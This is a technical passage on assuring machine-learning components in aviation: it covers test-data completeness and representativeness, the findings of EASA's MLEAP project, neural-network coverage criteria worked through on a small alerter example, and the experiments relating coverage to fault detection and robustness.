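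Completeness is relative to the stated ranges. The ODD for vertical manoeuvres in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* allows altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute. All 55 million VerticalCAS cells together would cover about 6% of this ODD. Stefani and colleagues chose their ranges to demonstrate the method, but a reviewer who sees "100% coverage" should first ask for the ranges.

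### Matching the traffic in service

EASA also wants test data to be representative, meaning that their distribution should resemble what the component will meet in operation. This can conflict with completeness. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 falls in the alerter's failing cell. A random sample of 10,000 operational encounters then has a 37% chance of containing none from that cell. Testing every cell in the grid always includes it, but the resulting failure rate of one in twelve would far overstate how often pilots meet the fault.

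An engineer can get a realistic error rate from a grid by weighting each cell's result by how often its conditions occur in service, but those frequencies are often unknown. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* leaves the distribution column blank for everything except constants, because the entries depend on data that the developer has yet to collect. If the developer later fills in the column from that same data, comparing the two can't reveal a mismatch. The frequencies have to come from an independent source, such as traffic records.

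According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), most research deals only with completeness. The paper describes ForMuLA, a 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, as the most direct attempt at representativeness, but notes that it tested only one simple feature, with one significance test. Matching parameters one at a time has the same weakness as covering them one at a time, because the distances and speeds in a data set can each look realistic while the dangerous combinations are missing.

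### What MLEAP found

EASA's MLEAP project is the broadest trial so far of methods for judging data in aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it from 2022 to 2024. They found more than 80 methods, selected about 20 for testing, and tried the most promising on aviation data. The data included tables for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, and photographs of dents and lightning strikes on aircraft. EASA hosted the presentation of the results in July 2024 (EASA, 2024).

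| Method | How it works | What the project found |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Plots many variables on a few axes; an even scatter suggests good data | The ACAS Xu data were complete but heavily unbalanced |
| Graph-based search | Lists the broadest combinations of values with too few samples | Useful for completeness, but best with a few categories, and the answer depends on the chosen threshold |
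| Entropy | Compares how much the images in each class vary | A coarse first check, because a class may differ simply by being harder |
| Cleanlab, an open-source tool | Flags outliers, duplicates and probable labelling errors | It flagged 284 of 3,659 dent photographs for training as blurry and 143 as near duplicates |
| Similarity of speech recordings | Converts recordings to lists of numbers and compares them | None of the four conversions tried captured meaning |

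The ACAS Xu result shows that completeness and representativeness are separate properties. The data came from the system's own lookup tables, so they covered the whole operational design domain, but sharper manoeuvres appeared far more often than others. The consortium questioned whether such data were representative or even easy to learn from.

Counting the images of each damage type is enough to find the largest gap in the damage photographs. The project had 5,225 images of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes, and only three of the lightning-strike images were for testing. It aimed to detect damage with more than 95% accuracy. If a model detects the damage in all three test images, its true detection rate for lightning strikes could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Overall accuracy would not reveal poor detection of lightning strikes, because dents make up more than 99% of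 the test set.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) concludes that almost no tools exist specifically for assessing whether data are complete or representative. The methods the project tested measure related properties, such as variety or similarity, and an expert has to interpret the results. The report also describes a necessary trade-off, since developers must over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them properly, which makes the data less representative. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and no method isolated the effect of any of them. An applicant can therefore use these methods to find problems in the data, but if a method finds none, that is only weak evidence that the data are good enough.

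### Why camera images are harder

The cells for the alerter and VerticalCAS divide the ranges of the network's inputs into intervals. If the sign reader's 49,152 inputs were divided the same way, with only two intervals each, the number of cells would have 14,797 digits, and nearly all of the cells would contain meaningless noise.

Engineers therefore describe the scene instead of the pixels. For the sign reader, the parameters might be the distance to the sign, the viewing angle, the height of the sun, rain, dirt on the lens and the type of sign. Dividing each of these six parameters into five intervals gives 15,625 cells, which is a realistic number to test. Carmakers similarly use classification trees, which split conditions such as the weather into cases that testers combine into scenarios. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a full ODD is too complex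 for tree-like structures alone.

Someone also has to record scene parameters when collecting each image, because a camera does not measure rain or the height of the sun. Without these records, the developer cannot tell which cells the existing images fill.

The more serious loss is that a test is weaker evidence about the rest of its cell. In the alerter, the score can change by at most 0.3 between the centre of a small cell and any other point in it. If the centre scores above 0.3, every point in the cell therefore scores above zero, and this holds for six of the twelve cells. A cell of scenes has no such limit. Two photographs may share the same distance, light and weather, yet the network may misread only the one with a fuel truck behind the sign. The two may also activate quite different neurons, and detecting this requires separate measures of internal activity.

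Adding "objects behind the sign" to the parameters would help with the truck. But the next failure may come from a puddle's reflection or a paint repair, and the list of parameters can grow only as fast as people think of new ones.

Simulation is good at covering combinations of conditions that people have already identified. It can produce a correctly labelled image of a sign in heavy rain at sunset on demand, and it can vary the rain while keeping everything else fixed. It is also the only acceptable source of scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. For VerticalCAS, whose inputs are altitudes, rates and times, a simulator can supply the same kind of numbers that the network would receive in flight.

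A simulator gives the network rendered images instead of camera photographs. Glare, lens flaws and wear on signs appear only if a programmer included them, and the network may react to some feature of the rendered images that no photograph has. A simulator also cannot establish how often each scene occurs in service, because its user sets the frequencies.

Altering existing photographs, for example by flipping or brightening them, also has limits. When the MLEAP team added altered copies to its damage photographs, the points on the plot became denser but covered a smaller area. The team took this to mean that the dataset had become more complete but less representative. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence for either conclusion, but altered copies do not add new examples of damage.

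A developer can test the simulator by photographing real signs in a sample of the cells and comparing the network's results on the photographs and the simulated images. If the network fails in different cells on the two sets, its passes in simulation are not evidence of how it will perform with the real camera. If the results agree, they support using the simulator for similar scenes. That support is weakest for rare and dangerous scenes, because there are few photographs of them to compare.

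## How neural network coverage is measured

Neural network coverage measures how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised, whereas a grid of cells shows only where the tests fall in the operating domain. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) argue that the more of a network's behaviour the tests exercise, the lower the chance of undetected bugs. Only experiments can settle whether high coverage scores go with finding faults. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, list nearly fifty coverage measures from 2017 to 2025.

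Five tests of the alerter are enough to compare the main coverage measures. Test A is the earlier test of R1. The last row shows the known failing input, which is not in the test set and is included only for comparison.

| Test | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Alert | Alert (R1) |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.1 | Silent | Silent (R2) |
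| C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Alert | Alert (R1) |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Silent | Silent (R2) |
| E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | Silent | None |
| *Failing input* | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | Silent | Alert (R1) |

### Neurons that switch on

The oldest measure is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered once any test takes its output above a threshold *t*:

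neuron coverage = neurons with an output above *t* in at least one test ÷ all neurons

(The formula printed in the paper has "for all" tests, but the definition in words and the algorithm both count a neuron after one activation.)

At *t* = 0, test A covers h1 and test B covers h2, so the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. The two are similarly easy to satisfy, since each statement only has to run once and each neuron only has to activate once. Some real networks are as easy to cover as the alerter. Sekhon (2019) reached 100% with two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, because most inputs activate all of its neurons (*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*).

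The developer chooses the threshold, and the score depends heavily on it. A and B still score 100% at *t* = 0.2, but their score falls to 50% at 0.5, because h2 gets no higher than 0.3, and to 0% at 0.75. Published experiments use all of these values. A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but the extra tests may be irrelevant. For instance, h2 exceeds 0.75 only if x1 and x2 add up to more than 1.75, which puts x1 above 0.75, far from the region of R1.

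Pei and colleagues explain the need for coverage with a network that tells faces from cars. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Random tests would rarely include such a face, so they would usually miss the error. Tests that achieve full neuron coverage can also miss it, because a photograph of an ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car covers the other. The alerter's fault has the same form, since it appears only when h1 and h2 are both well above zero.

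### Ranges, extremes and rankings

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, replaces "on" and "off" with finer distinctions. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, give compact definitions. The developer first records the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training data. For *k*-multisection coverage, they then cut each neuron's range into *k* equal sections:

*k*-multisection coverage = sections that contain an output from at least one test ÷ (*k* × number of neurons)

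Neuron coverage requires only one output above the threshold from each neuron, whereas this criterion requires outputs throughout each neuron's range. Suppose both of the alerter's neurons range from 0 to 1 and *k* is 5. Tests A and B put h1 in two sections (at 0.7 and 0) and h2 in two (at 0 and 0.3), for a score of 4 out of 10. C and E add one section each and D adds none, so the five tests together score 6 out of 10.

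This score also depends on a setting, *k*. With *k* = 2, A and B cover 3 of 4 sections, but with *k* = 1,000 they cover 4 of 2,000. A test can reach only one section per neuron, so full coverage at *k* = 1,000, a common setting in experiments, takes at least 1,000 tests.

Finer sections would not help detect the alerter's fault. The failing input has the same h1 as test A (0.7) and the same h2 as test B (0.3), so for any value of *k* it falls in sections that A and B have already covered. A tool that keeps only the inputs that raise this score would therefore discard it.

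Two related criteria measure coverage outside the recorded range. Each neuron has two regions there, one below the minimum and one above the maximum. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all these regions that the tests reach. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions. The developer can move the boundaries outwards by a multiple of each neuron's standard deviation so that only more extreme values count.

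No input in the alerter's ODD can take either neuron above 1, so tests A to E score 0 out of 2 on strong activation. The earlier example outside the ODD, x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 1.4, gives h1 = 1.3 and would raise the score to 1 out of 2. In practice, the training data may not cover a neuron's full range. A test inside the ODD can then cross a boundary, which is a useful sign that the training data were sparse around that input.

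The lower boundary is a problem for ReLU neurons, whose output never goes below 0. Guo and colleagues' definition requires an output below the minimum, so no test can reach the two lower regions, and A to E score 0 out of 4 on boundary coverage. Feng and colleagues' definition includes the minimum, so an output of 0 counts and the same five tests score 2 out of 4.

Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. With *k* = 1, A and B together reach 100% on the alerter, because h1 is the more active neuron in A and h2 is in B. Each test covers *k* neurons per layer on its own, so the criterion can't distinguish one test from another. Feng and colleagues found that about 1% of a test set is enough to reach the whole set's score. A variant counts the distinct combinations of top neurons instead.

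### Neurons as conditions and decisions

MC/DC requires evidence that each condition changes a decision by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, carry the idea over to networks by treating each neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the layer before. Their closest equivalent to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage. It applies to pairs of one condition neuron and one decision neuron, and a pair counts as covered if the set contains two tests between which:

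- the condition neuron switches on or off;
- no other neuron in its layer switches;
- the decision neuron switches.

The score is the fraction of pairs that are covered. The alerter has two pairs, h1 with y and h2 with y, where y "switches" when the alert starts or stops.

A and B, which had full neuron coverage, score 0 out of 2 here because both hidden neurons switch between them. Adding C and D gives the set all four activation patterns: only h1 is on in A, only h2 in B, both in C and neither in D. Between A and D, only h1 switches and the alert stops, so the pair of h1 and y is covered. The pair of h2 and y is not covered, because the output stays the same when only h2 switches: the alerter alerts in both A and C and is silent in both B and D. The score is therefore 1 out of 2. Adding E raises it to 2 out of 2 because, between A and E, h1 stays on, h2 switches on and the alert stops.

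The five tests achieve full neuron coverage and full sign-sign coverage, and they exercise every activation pattern. However, none of them violates R1 or R2, so they have not found the fault.

Another criterion, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, requires covering every activation pattern. They consider it intractable for real networks and rank it as stricter than sign-sign coverage. That ranking does not hold for the alerter, where A to D cover every pattern but only one of the two pairs. This is because the patterns describe hidden neurons, while these pairs also involve the output.

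Even this criterion does not reveal the fault, because C and the failing input have the same pattern. When both neurons are on, the alerter computes y = 2.8 − 4·x1 − 2·x2, which is positive on one side of a line and negative on the other. This pattern covers a quarter of the square, and the fault takes up 4% of that quarter, so one test there will usually miss it.

Test E comes closer to the fault than its score suggests. With h1 = 0.4 and h2 off, the alerter would score 0.2 and alert, so h2 is suppressing the alert. Neither requirement calls for this, and an engineer who asked why it happens would soon look at R1. But sign-sign coverage only records the pair as covered, and E can't fail because it has no expected result.

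The criterion is also looser than MC/DC in that it lets the other neurons change in value as long as they don't switch on or off. For example, when the input changes from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.56), h2 switches on, h1 stays on and the alert stops, so the pair of h2 and y counts as covered. But h1 also drops from 0.3 to 0.11, which would have stopped the alert even if h2 had stayed off.

Sun and colleagues add three variants for changes in value, because a network's output can change a great deal without any neuron switching. The developer has to decide how large a change counts. The scores below use the settings that Sun and colleagues chose for their experiments and call experimental. The decision neuron's value must at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, while any change in the condition neuron counts.

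| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Score of tests A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches, and no other in its layer does | Switches | 2 of 2 |
| Value-sign | Changes in value, with no switch in its layer | Switches | 2 of 2 (C with E) |
| Sign-value | Switches, and no other in its layer does | Changes in value without switching | 1 of 2 (h2, from A with C) |
| Value-value | Changes in value, with no switch in its layer | Changes in value without switching | 0 of 2 |

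If a 5% change were enough for sign-value coverage, B and E would cover the missing pair and the score would be 2 out of 2. Value-sign coverage is the most relevant to the fault, because C and the failing input turn on the same neurons but only C produces the alert. C and E differ in the same way, though, so the set reaches full value-sign coverage without the failing input.

Sekhon objects that these criteria ignore how neurons in the same layer combine, and proposes a criterion based on triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. Tests must produce every on-off combination of each pair of neurons in a triplet. On three LeNet networks, ten random inputs averaged 8.9% on this measure and 30.5% on neuron coverage. With 550 generated inputs, the averages were 31% and 98.5%.

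Some of the missing coverage may be impossible to achieve. In the alerter, y can't be positive while h1 is off, so no test set can cover every combination of those two. The highest possible score is 2 out of 3, which A to D already reach. When a tool reports a gap in conventional code, an engineer can usually read the code to see whether any input could reach it, but determining this for a large network takes a mathematical proof.

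### Neurons that matter to the decision

All of these criteria treat every neuron alike, although some influence the output far more than others. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, estimate this influence with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output. It divides the output value among the neurons of the previous layer, in proportion to each neuron's activation times its weight, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input. In test C, h1 contributes 0.55 to the score and h2 contributes −0.15, so the score of 0.2 splits into a relevance of 0.275 for h1 and −0.075 for h2.

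Importance-driven coverage then takes four steps:

1. Compute the relevance of each neuron in a chosen layer for all the training data.
2. Keep the *m* neurons with the highest total.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training outputs into clusters of similar values. An automatic quality measure sets the number of clusters for each neuron.
4. Assign each test to the nearest combination of clusters, and divide the number of combinations reached by the number possible.

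Suppose the alerter's training outputs cluster around 0 and 0.6 for h1, and around 0 and 0.4 for h2, giving four combinations. Tests A to D reach only three of them, because A and C both fall in "h1 high, h2 low". The fourth, with both high, contains the failing input. With this criterion, the tester would therefore look in the right part of the square, which neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage did not indicate. However, any input in the missing combination fills the gap, including E, and a test picked at random from the inputs assigned to that combination would violate R1 only 8% of the time.

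*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces each decision through the whole network instead of one layer. In each layer, it selects neurons in descending order of positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output. These neurons form the input's critical decision path. The method then groups the training data's paths into *k* clusters per class and merges each cluster into a typical path, dropping neurons that appear in less than a fraction β of the cluster's paths.

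A test's similarity to a typical path, layer by layer, is the number of neurons they share divided by the number in either. The method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal buckets and counts those that the tests fill:

structure-based path coverage = buckets filled ÷ (classes × clusters per class × layers × buckets per layer)

With ten classes, four clusters per class, five layers, and 200 buckets for each cluster in each layer, there are 40,000 buckets to fill. Some of them can't be reached. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the similarity can only be 0, ½ or 1, so most of the 200 buckets would always stay empty.

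Xie and colleagues tested whether the network's decisions depend on the paths. In VGG16, an image classifier, the paths at α = 0.8 contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed every prediction, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.5% of them.

The same technique identifies the right neuron in the alerter but doesn't show that anything is wrong. If we treat silence as a second output with the score −y, h2 adds 0.9 to that score at the failing input and h1 subtracts 0.7, so the path consists of h2 alone. The path for test B, where silence is correct, also consists of h2 alone. An activation-based version of the criterion also compares the values along the path with those of the most similar training example. If B were that example, the difference would be zero, because h2 is 0.3 for both inputs and h1 is not on the path.

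### Distance from the training data

Surprise coverage rests on a different idea, that a good test set should range from inputs much like the training data to inputs quite unlike it. Each test gets a surprise value, which measures how far its neuron outputs are from those of the training examples. The distance-based version uses Euclidean distance, and the likelihood-based version estimates how probable such outputs are under the training data. The developer sets an upper limit *u* and divides the range from 0 to *u* into *n* equal buckets:

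surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test ÷ *n*

In a simplified example, surprise is the plain distance from an input to the nearest training example. The training data are A, B and D, and surprise values up to 0.5 are divided into five buckets. C has a surprise of 0.16 and E has 0.41, so together they cover two of the five buckets. The failing input is 0.3 from A and would fill a third bucket. However, an aircraft at x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 1, for which the alerter correctly alerts, has a surprise of about 0.25 and fills the same bucket. Surprise measures how unusual an input is but not in what way, so a test set can fill that bucket with a harmless input and miss the failing one.

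Gerasimou and colleagues followed the original settings, using 1,000 buckets with upper limits of 2 for the distance-based version and 2,000 for the likelihood-based one. Each test fills at most one bucket, so a set of 500 tests could not score above 50%. The upper limit matters as much because setting it too high creates buckets that no realistic input can reach.

### Generating tests from coverage

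Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. In the usual loop, as Guo and colleagues describe it, a tool alters existing inputs (called seeds), runs the network on the altered versions and uses the change in coverage to decide which to alter next. It stops when coverage reaches a target score or time runs out. DeepHunter alters inputs at random, which is called fuzzing. ADAPT, another tool that *RobOT* (2021) describes, switches between several strategies.

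DeepXplore has a more directed method. It needs at least two networks trained separately for the same task, and a seed that they all classify alike. It picks one of the networks and one neuron that no test has activated, then adjusts the input to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original class) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. DeepXplore adjusts the input by gradient ascent, computing how the expression changes with each input value and taking a small step in the direction that increases the expression fastest. After each step, it enforces limits such as valid pixel values. When the networks disagree, it saves the input as a test and updates the coverage.

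The alerter illustrates the part of this search that seeks coverage. If A is the only test at the start, h2 is uncovered. An "off" ReLU has a flat output, so the search has to increase the sum inside it, x1 + x2 − 1. Raising both inputs by the same amount increases that sum fastest, and a step of 0.1 each leads to (0.2, 0.9), where h2 = 0.1. At a threshold of 0, h2 is now covered. The alerter gives an alert at this input, as R1 requires, so the search stops without finding a failure. At a threshold of 0.2, the search takes one more step, to (0.3, 1.0), which is the failing input. If the test set had already contained B, h2 would have been covered at either threshold and the search would not have started.

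Sun and colleagues use linear programming to generate tests for their criteria. Once the tool fixes which neurons are on and off, the network is linear, and a solver can find the closest input to an existing test that meets the remaining conditions. This is a form of concolic testing, which combines a concrete run of the program with equations that describe other possible runs.

To cover the pair of h2 and y from test A, the solver would look for the nearest input at which h1 is still on, h2 is on and y is no longer positive. If distance is measured by the largest change in any one coordinate, as in the paper's experiments, that input is about (0.233, 0.933). It lies in R1's region, and the alerter is silent there, so the generated test finds the fault. Test E earns the same sign-sign score but misses the fault. The difference comes from the generated test's closeness to a test with a known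 answer, which the score does not measure, so a reviewer who sees only "2 out of 2" cannot tell which test the developer ran.

The solver is too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient search instead. Unlike the solver, this search may fail to find a suitable pair of inputs even when one exists.

A generated test also needs an expected result, which in DO-178C practice has to come from a requirement. DeepXplore uses agreement between networks as a substitute. Sekhon found that this method misses mistakes the networks share and, when the networks disagree, can flag an input that the tested network classified correctly. Sun and colleagues assume that a new input very close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. That works within a small enough distance, which the developer has to choose, but not for an input such as E that is far from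 every labelled example.

### How the cost grows

The amount of testing a criterion requires depends first on how many items the tests must cover. The counts below show how this number varies between criteria for one of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested, a digit classifier with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. They exclude the input and output layers.

| What the criterion counts | Number in this network | If every hidden layer were twice as wide |
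|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 152 | 2 times as many |
| Sections, with *k* = 1,000 | 152,000 | 2 times as many |
| Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | 2,860 | 4 times as many |
| Triplets | 63,195 | About 8 times as many |
| Activation patterns | Up to 2¹⁵², a number with 46 digits | Up to the square of that number |

The number of combinations in importance-driven coverage also grows exponentially, but with *m*, the number of neurons the developer chooses to include. Two clusters for each of the 84 neurons in one layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations. Gerasimou and colleagues therefore use 6 to 12 neurons. In their experiments, 6 neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and 12 gave between 4,096 and 69,984. On LeNet-4, moving from 6 neurons to 10 lowered the same test set's coverage score from 65.8% to 18.1%.

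The coverage measures also differ in how much computation they need per test. Neuron coverage takes one run of the network and one comparison per neuron. Keeping count of triplets is also feasible, as Sekhon's tool updated all 651,720 triplets in LeNet-5 in about two seconds. Sign-sign coverage compares pairs of tests, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), a guide to the DeepConcolic tool, gives an example in which the tool starts from 100 tests but reports sign-sign coverage of 0%, because checking all their pairs would take too much computation. The first test it generates raises the score to 0.00086%, equivalent to one pair in 116,000. DeepConcolic also has a relaxed version that lets several condition neurons switch together, in a proportion the user sets. This version is usually faster and reports higher scores, but it loses some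 of the independence that defines MC/DC.

Choosing a small test set by coverage takes further computing time. A common method repeatedly picks the test that adds the most new coverage and updates the scores. Feng and colleagues put the time on the order of *mn*² for *m* items to cover and *n* tests. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 tests, that is about 100 billion steps.

### Recent criteria, and networks built on attention

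Guo and colleagues describe FalsifyAI (2023), which is for networks that control a machine and run repeatedly on changing sensor signals. One of its measures counts the neurons that stay active for a set length of time. Avionics networks often work this way, and tests of single inputs would miss a fault that appears only after several seconds of steady approach. Markov Chain Coverage (2025) builds on critical decision paths. It treats the steps from one layer to the next as transitions with probabilities and measures how far the test data's probabilities differ from the training data's. It then divides the range of differences into buckets and counts how many the tests fill.

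For each layer of *m* neurons, NeuraL Coverage, from 2023, computes how much each neuron's output varies across the tests (its variance) and how much each pair of outputs varies together (their covariance). It adds up the absolute values of these numbers, divides by *m*², and sums the results over the layers. It is designed to use continuous outputs, without thresholds, buckets or other settings to tune.

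Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NeuraL Coverage does not qualify as a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. In the alerter, inputs A and B give the hidden layer a NeuraL Coverage of 0.0625. Adding the failing input lowers this to about 0.044, even though that input is the most valuable test.

The designers handle this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, which here would discard the failing input. This also makes the result depend on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. They accept that the measure could still help guide test generation. But it has no maximum, so a developer could not say what fraction of the work was done or when to stop. That is a serious drawback for certification, where an applicant and an authority have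 to agree in advance on what is enough.

Current work still uses the early measures. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports neuron coverage and top-*k* coverage, along with the share of decision-critical neurons that the tests activate. It sets *k* to 3 for handwritten digits, 5 for small photographs and 30 for the large photographs of ImageNet, on the grounds that larger networks need a larger *k*. This is sensible, but it means top-*k* scores from different networks are not comparable.

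Most of these criteria assume a network in which the weights between neurons are fixed after training. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to set how much each patch influences the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called the query, the key and the value, and compares one patch's query with another's key to set how strongly the second patch's value counts. The strength of these connections therefore changes with every image. A transformer that reads signs could misread one because it gave too much weight to a truck in another patch, and the count of active neurons might still look normal.

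*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), a study of transformers that process text, lists criteria built on queries, keys and values as future work. It also calls for criteria that do not depend on the order of the inputs, and for guidance on how many tests to use and which baseline data should set the neurons' normal ranges, since both choices are now largely arbitrary. Vision transformers use the same attention mechanism, so an applicant using one would probably have to adapt a criterion designed for simpler networks and justify the adaptation to the authority.

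## What the experiments say about neural network coverage

A developer might use neural network coverage to judge whether a test set is good at finding faults, to guide a search for failing inputs, or to choose tests for retraining the network. Each use needs its own evidence, because a coverage measure could work well for one use and badly for another. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and almost all the evidence comes from small image networks. None of the experiments below used a transformer or an airborne system.

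Four public datasets recur in the experiments: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View).

### Coverage and the number of faults found

A fair comparison has to allow for the size of the test sets. Adding a test can't lower the score on most coverage criteria or the number of faults found, so larger sets tend to do better on both. With the alerter, one random test from R1's region has an 8% chance of hitting the fault, ten tests have a 58% chance and fifty have a 99% chance. In a study that compared small sets with large ones, coverage and the number of faults found would rise together even if the two had no other connection.

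Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, avoided this by comparing only test sets of equal size. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They scored each set on seven coverage criteria, counted the faults it exposed, and checked whether sets with higher scores exposed more faults. This gave 30 comparisons for each criterion.

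The experiments also included two measures of diversity, which depend on the test images and not on the network under test. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. Geometric diversity measures the volume that these lists span, which grows as the images become less alike. The second, simpler measure is the standard deviation of the numbers. In the table, a correlation is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time.

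| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

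The seven coverage criteria produced 18 significant positive correlations out of 210. About five would be expected by chance, so there may be a faint relationship, but no criterion showed it consistently. Geometric diversity had consistent but not strong correlations, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the six combinations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank.

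The experiment leaves out sign-sign coverage, the closest equivalent of MC/DC and the criterion that matters most to anyone used to DO-178C. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to include it, but they could not reproduce the published results on one network, and the tool crashed on the others. They also could not get importance-driven coverage to run, so the experiment does not show whether either criterion does better than the others.

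In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment to answer a different question, whether coverage is correlated with robustness. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 14 architectures. They then attacked each network with three methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error, and retrained it separately on the examples from each method. This gave them 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. For every network, they measured how well the dataset's original test images covered it and estimated its robustness. One of their estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's answer.

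Networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation, between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, was weak. This is good evidence that a well-covered network is not necessarily robust. But the experiment used the same test images on different networks, whereas an applicant for certification has one network and must decide whether the tests are good enough. The equal-size comparison is more relevant to that decision.

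Dong and colleagues also found that the criteria mostly rise and fall together. Neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage, top-*k* coverage and both kinds of surprise form one group, and the two criteria for extreme values form another. An applicant who reports high scores on five criteria may therefore have only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their explanation, which is that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. The first problem occurs in the alerter example, where the failing input falls in sections that tests A and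 B have already covered. The second arises because natural errors are rare, so most of the sections that a fine criterion requires tests to cover contain no errors.

### What counts as one fault

Many failing tests can share one fault. A network has no faulty line of code to point to, so researchers have to decide when two failures have the same cause.

Five tests of the alerter from the silent corner of R1's region, (0.3, 1.0), (0.3, 0.95), (0.29, 0.95), (0.28, 0.97) and (0.27, 0.99), all fail because h2 outweighs h1. The outputs of h1 and h2 fall in the same two sections every time, so the five tests together score only 2 out of 10 on *k*-multisection coverage with *k* = 5. Tests A to E score 6 out of 10, and none of them fails. The low-coverage set therefore finds five more failures than tests A to E, but only one more distinct fault.

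Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that only the second way of counting makes sense, because a test set that keeps exposing one weakness wastes effort. The choice affects their results. In their preliminary experiments, neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the total number of misclassified images.

Their alternative is to group similar mistakes and count each group as one fault:

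1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training and the test data.
2. Describe each one by its VGG-16 features, its correct label and the wrong label that the network gave it.
3. Compress these descriptions and run a clustering algorithm, which finds dense groups and sets the remaining images aside as noise.
4. Score a test set by the number of groups from which it contains at least one image.

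This produced between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check whether the images in a group share a cause, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. For each group, they retrained the network on 85% of the images and tested it on the rest. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the networks classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Images in the same group therefore tend to share a cause, though the groups are not completely distinct.

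One objection is that geometric diversity and the fault groups both come from VGG-16 features, so a varied test set might reach more fault groups only because it reaches more groups of every kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering all the test images, including the correctly classified ones. Test sets that reached more of these general groups did not reach more fault groups. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because they checked only two of the six combinations. The coverage criteria use the tested network's own neurons, so they lacked the possible advantage of sharing features with the fault groups.

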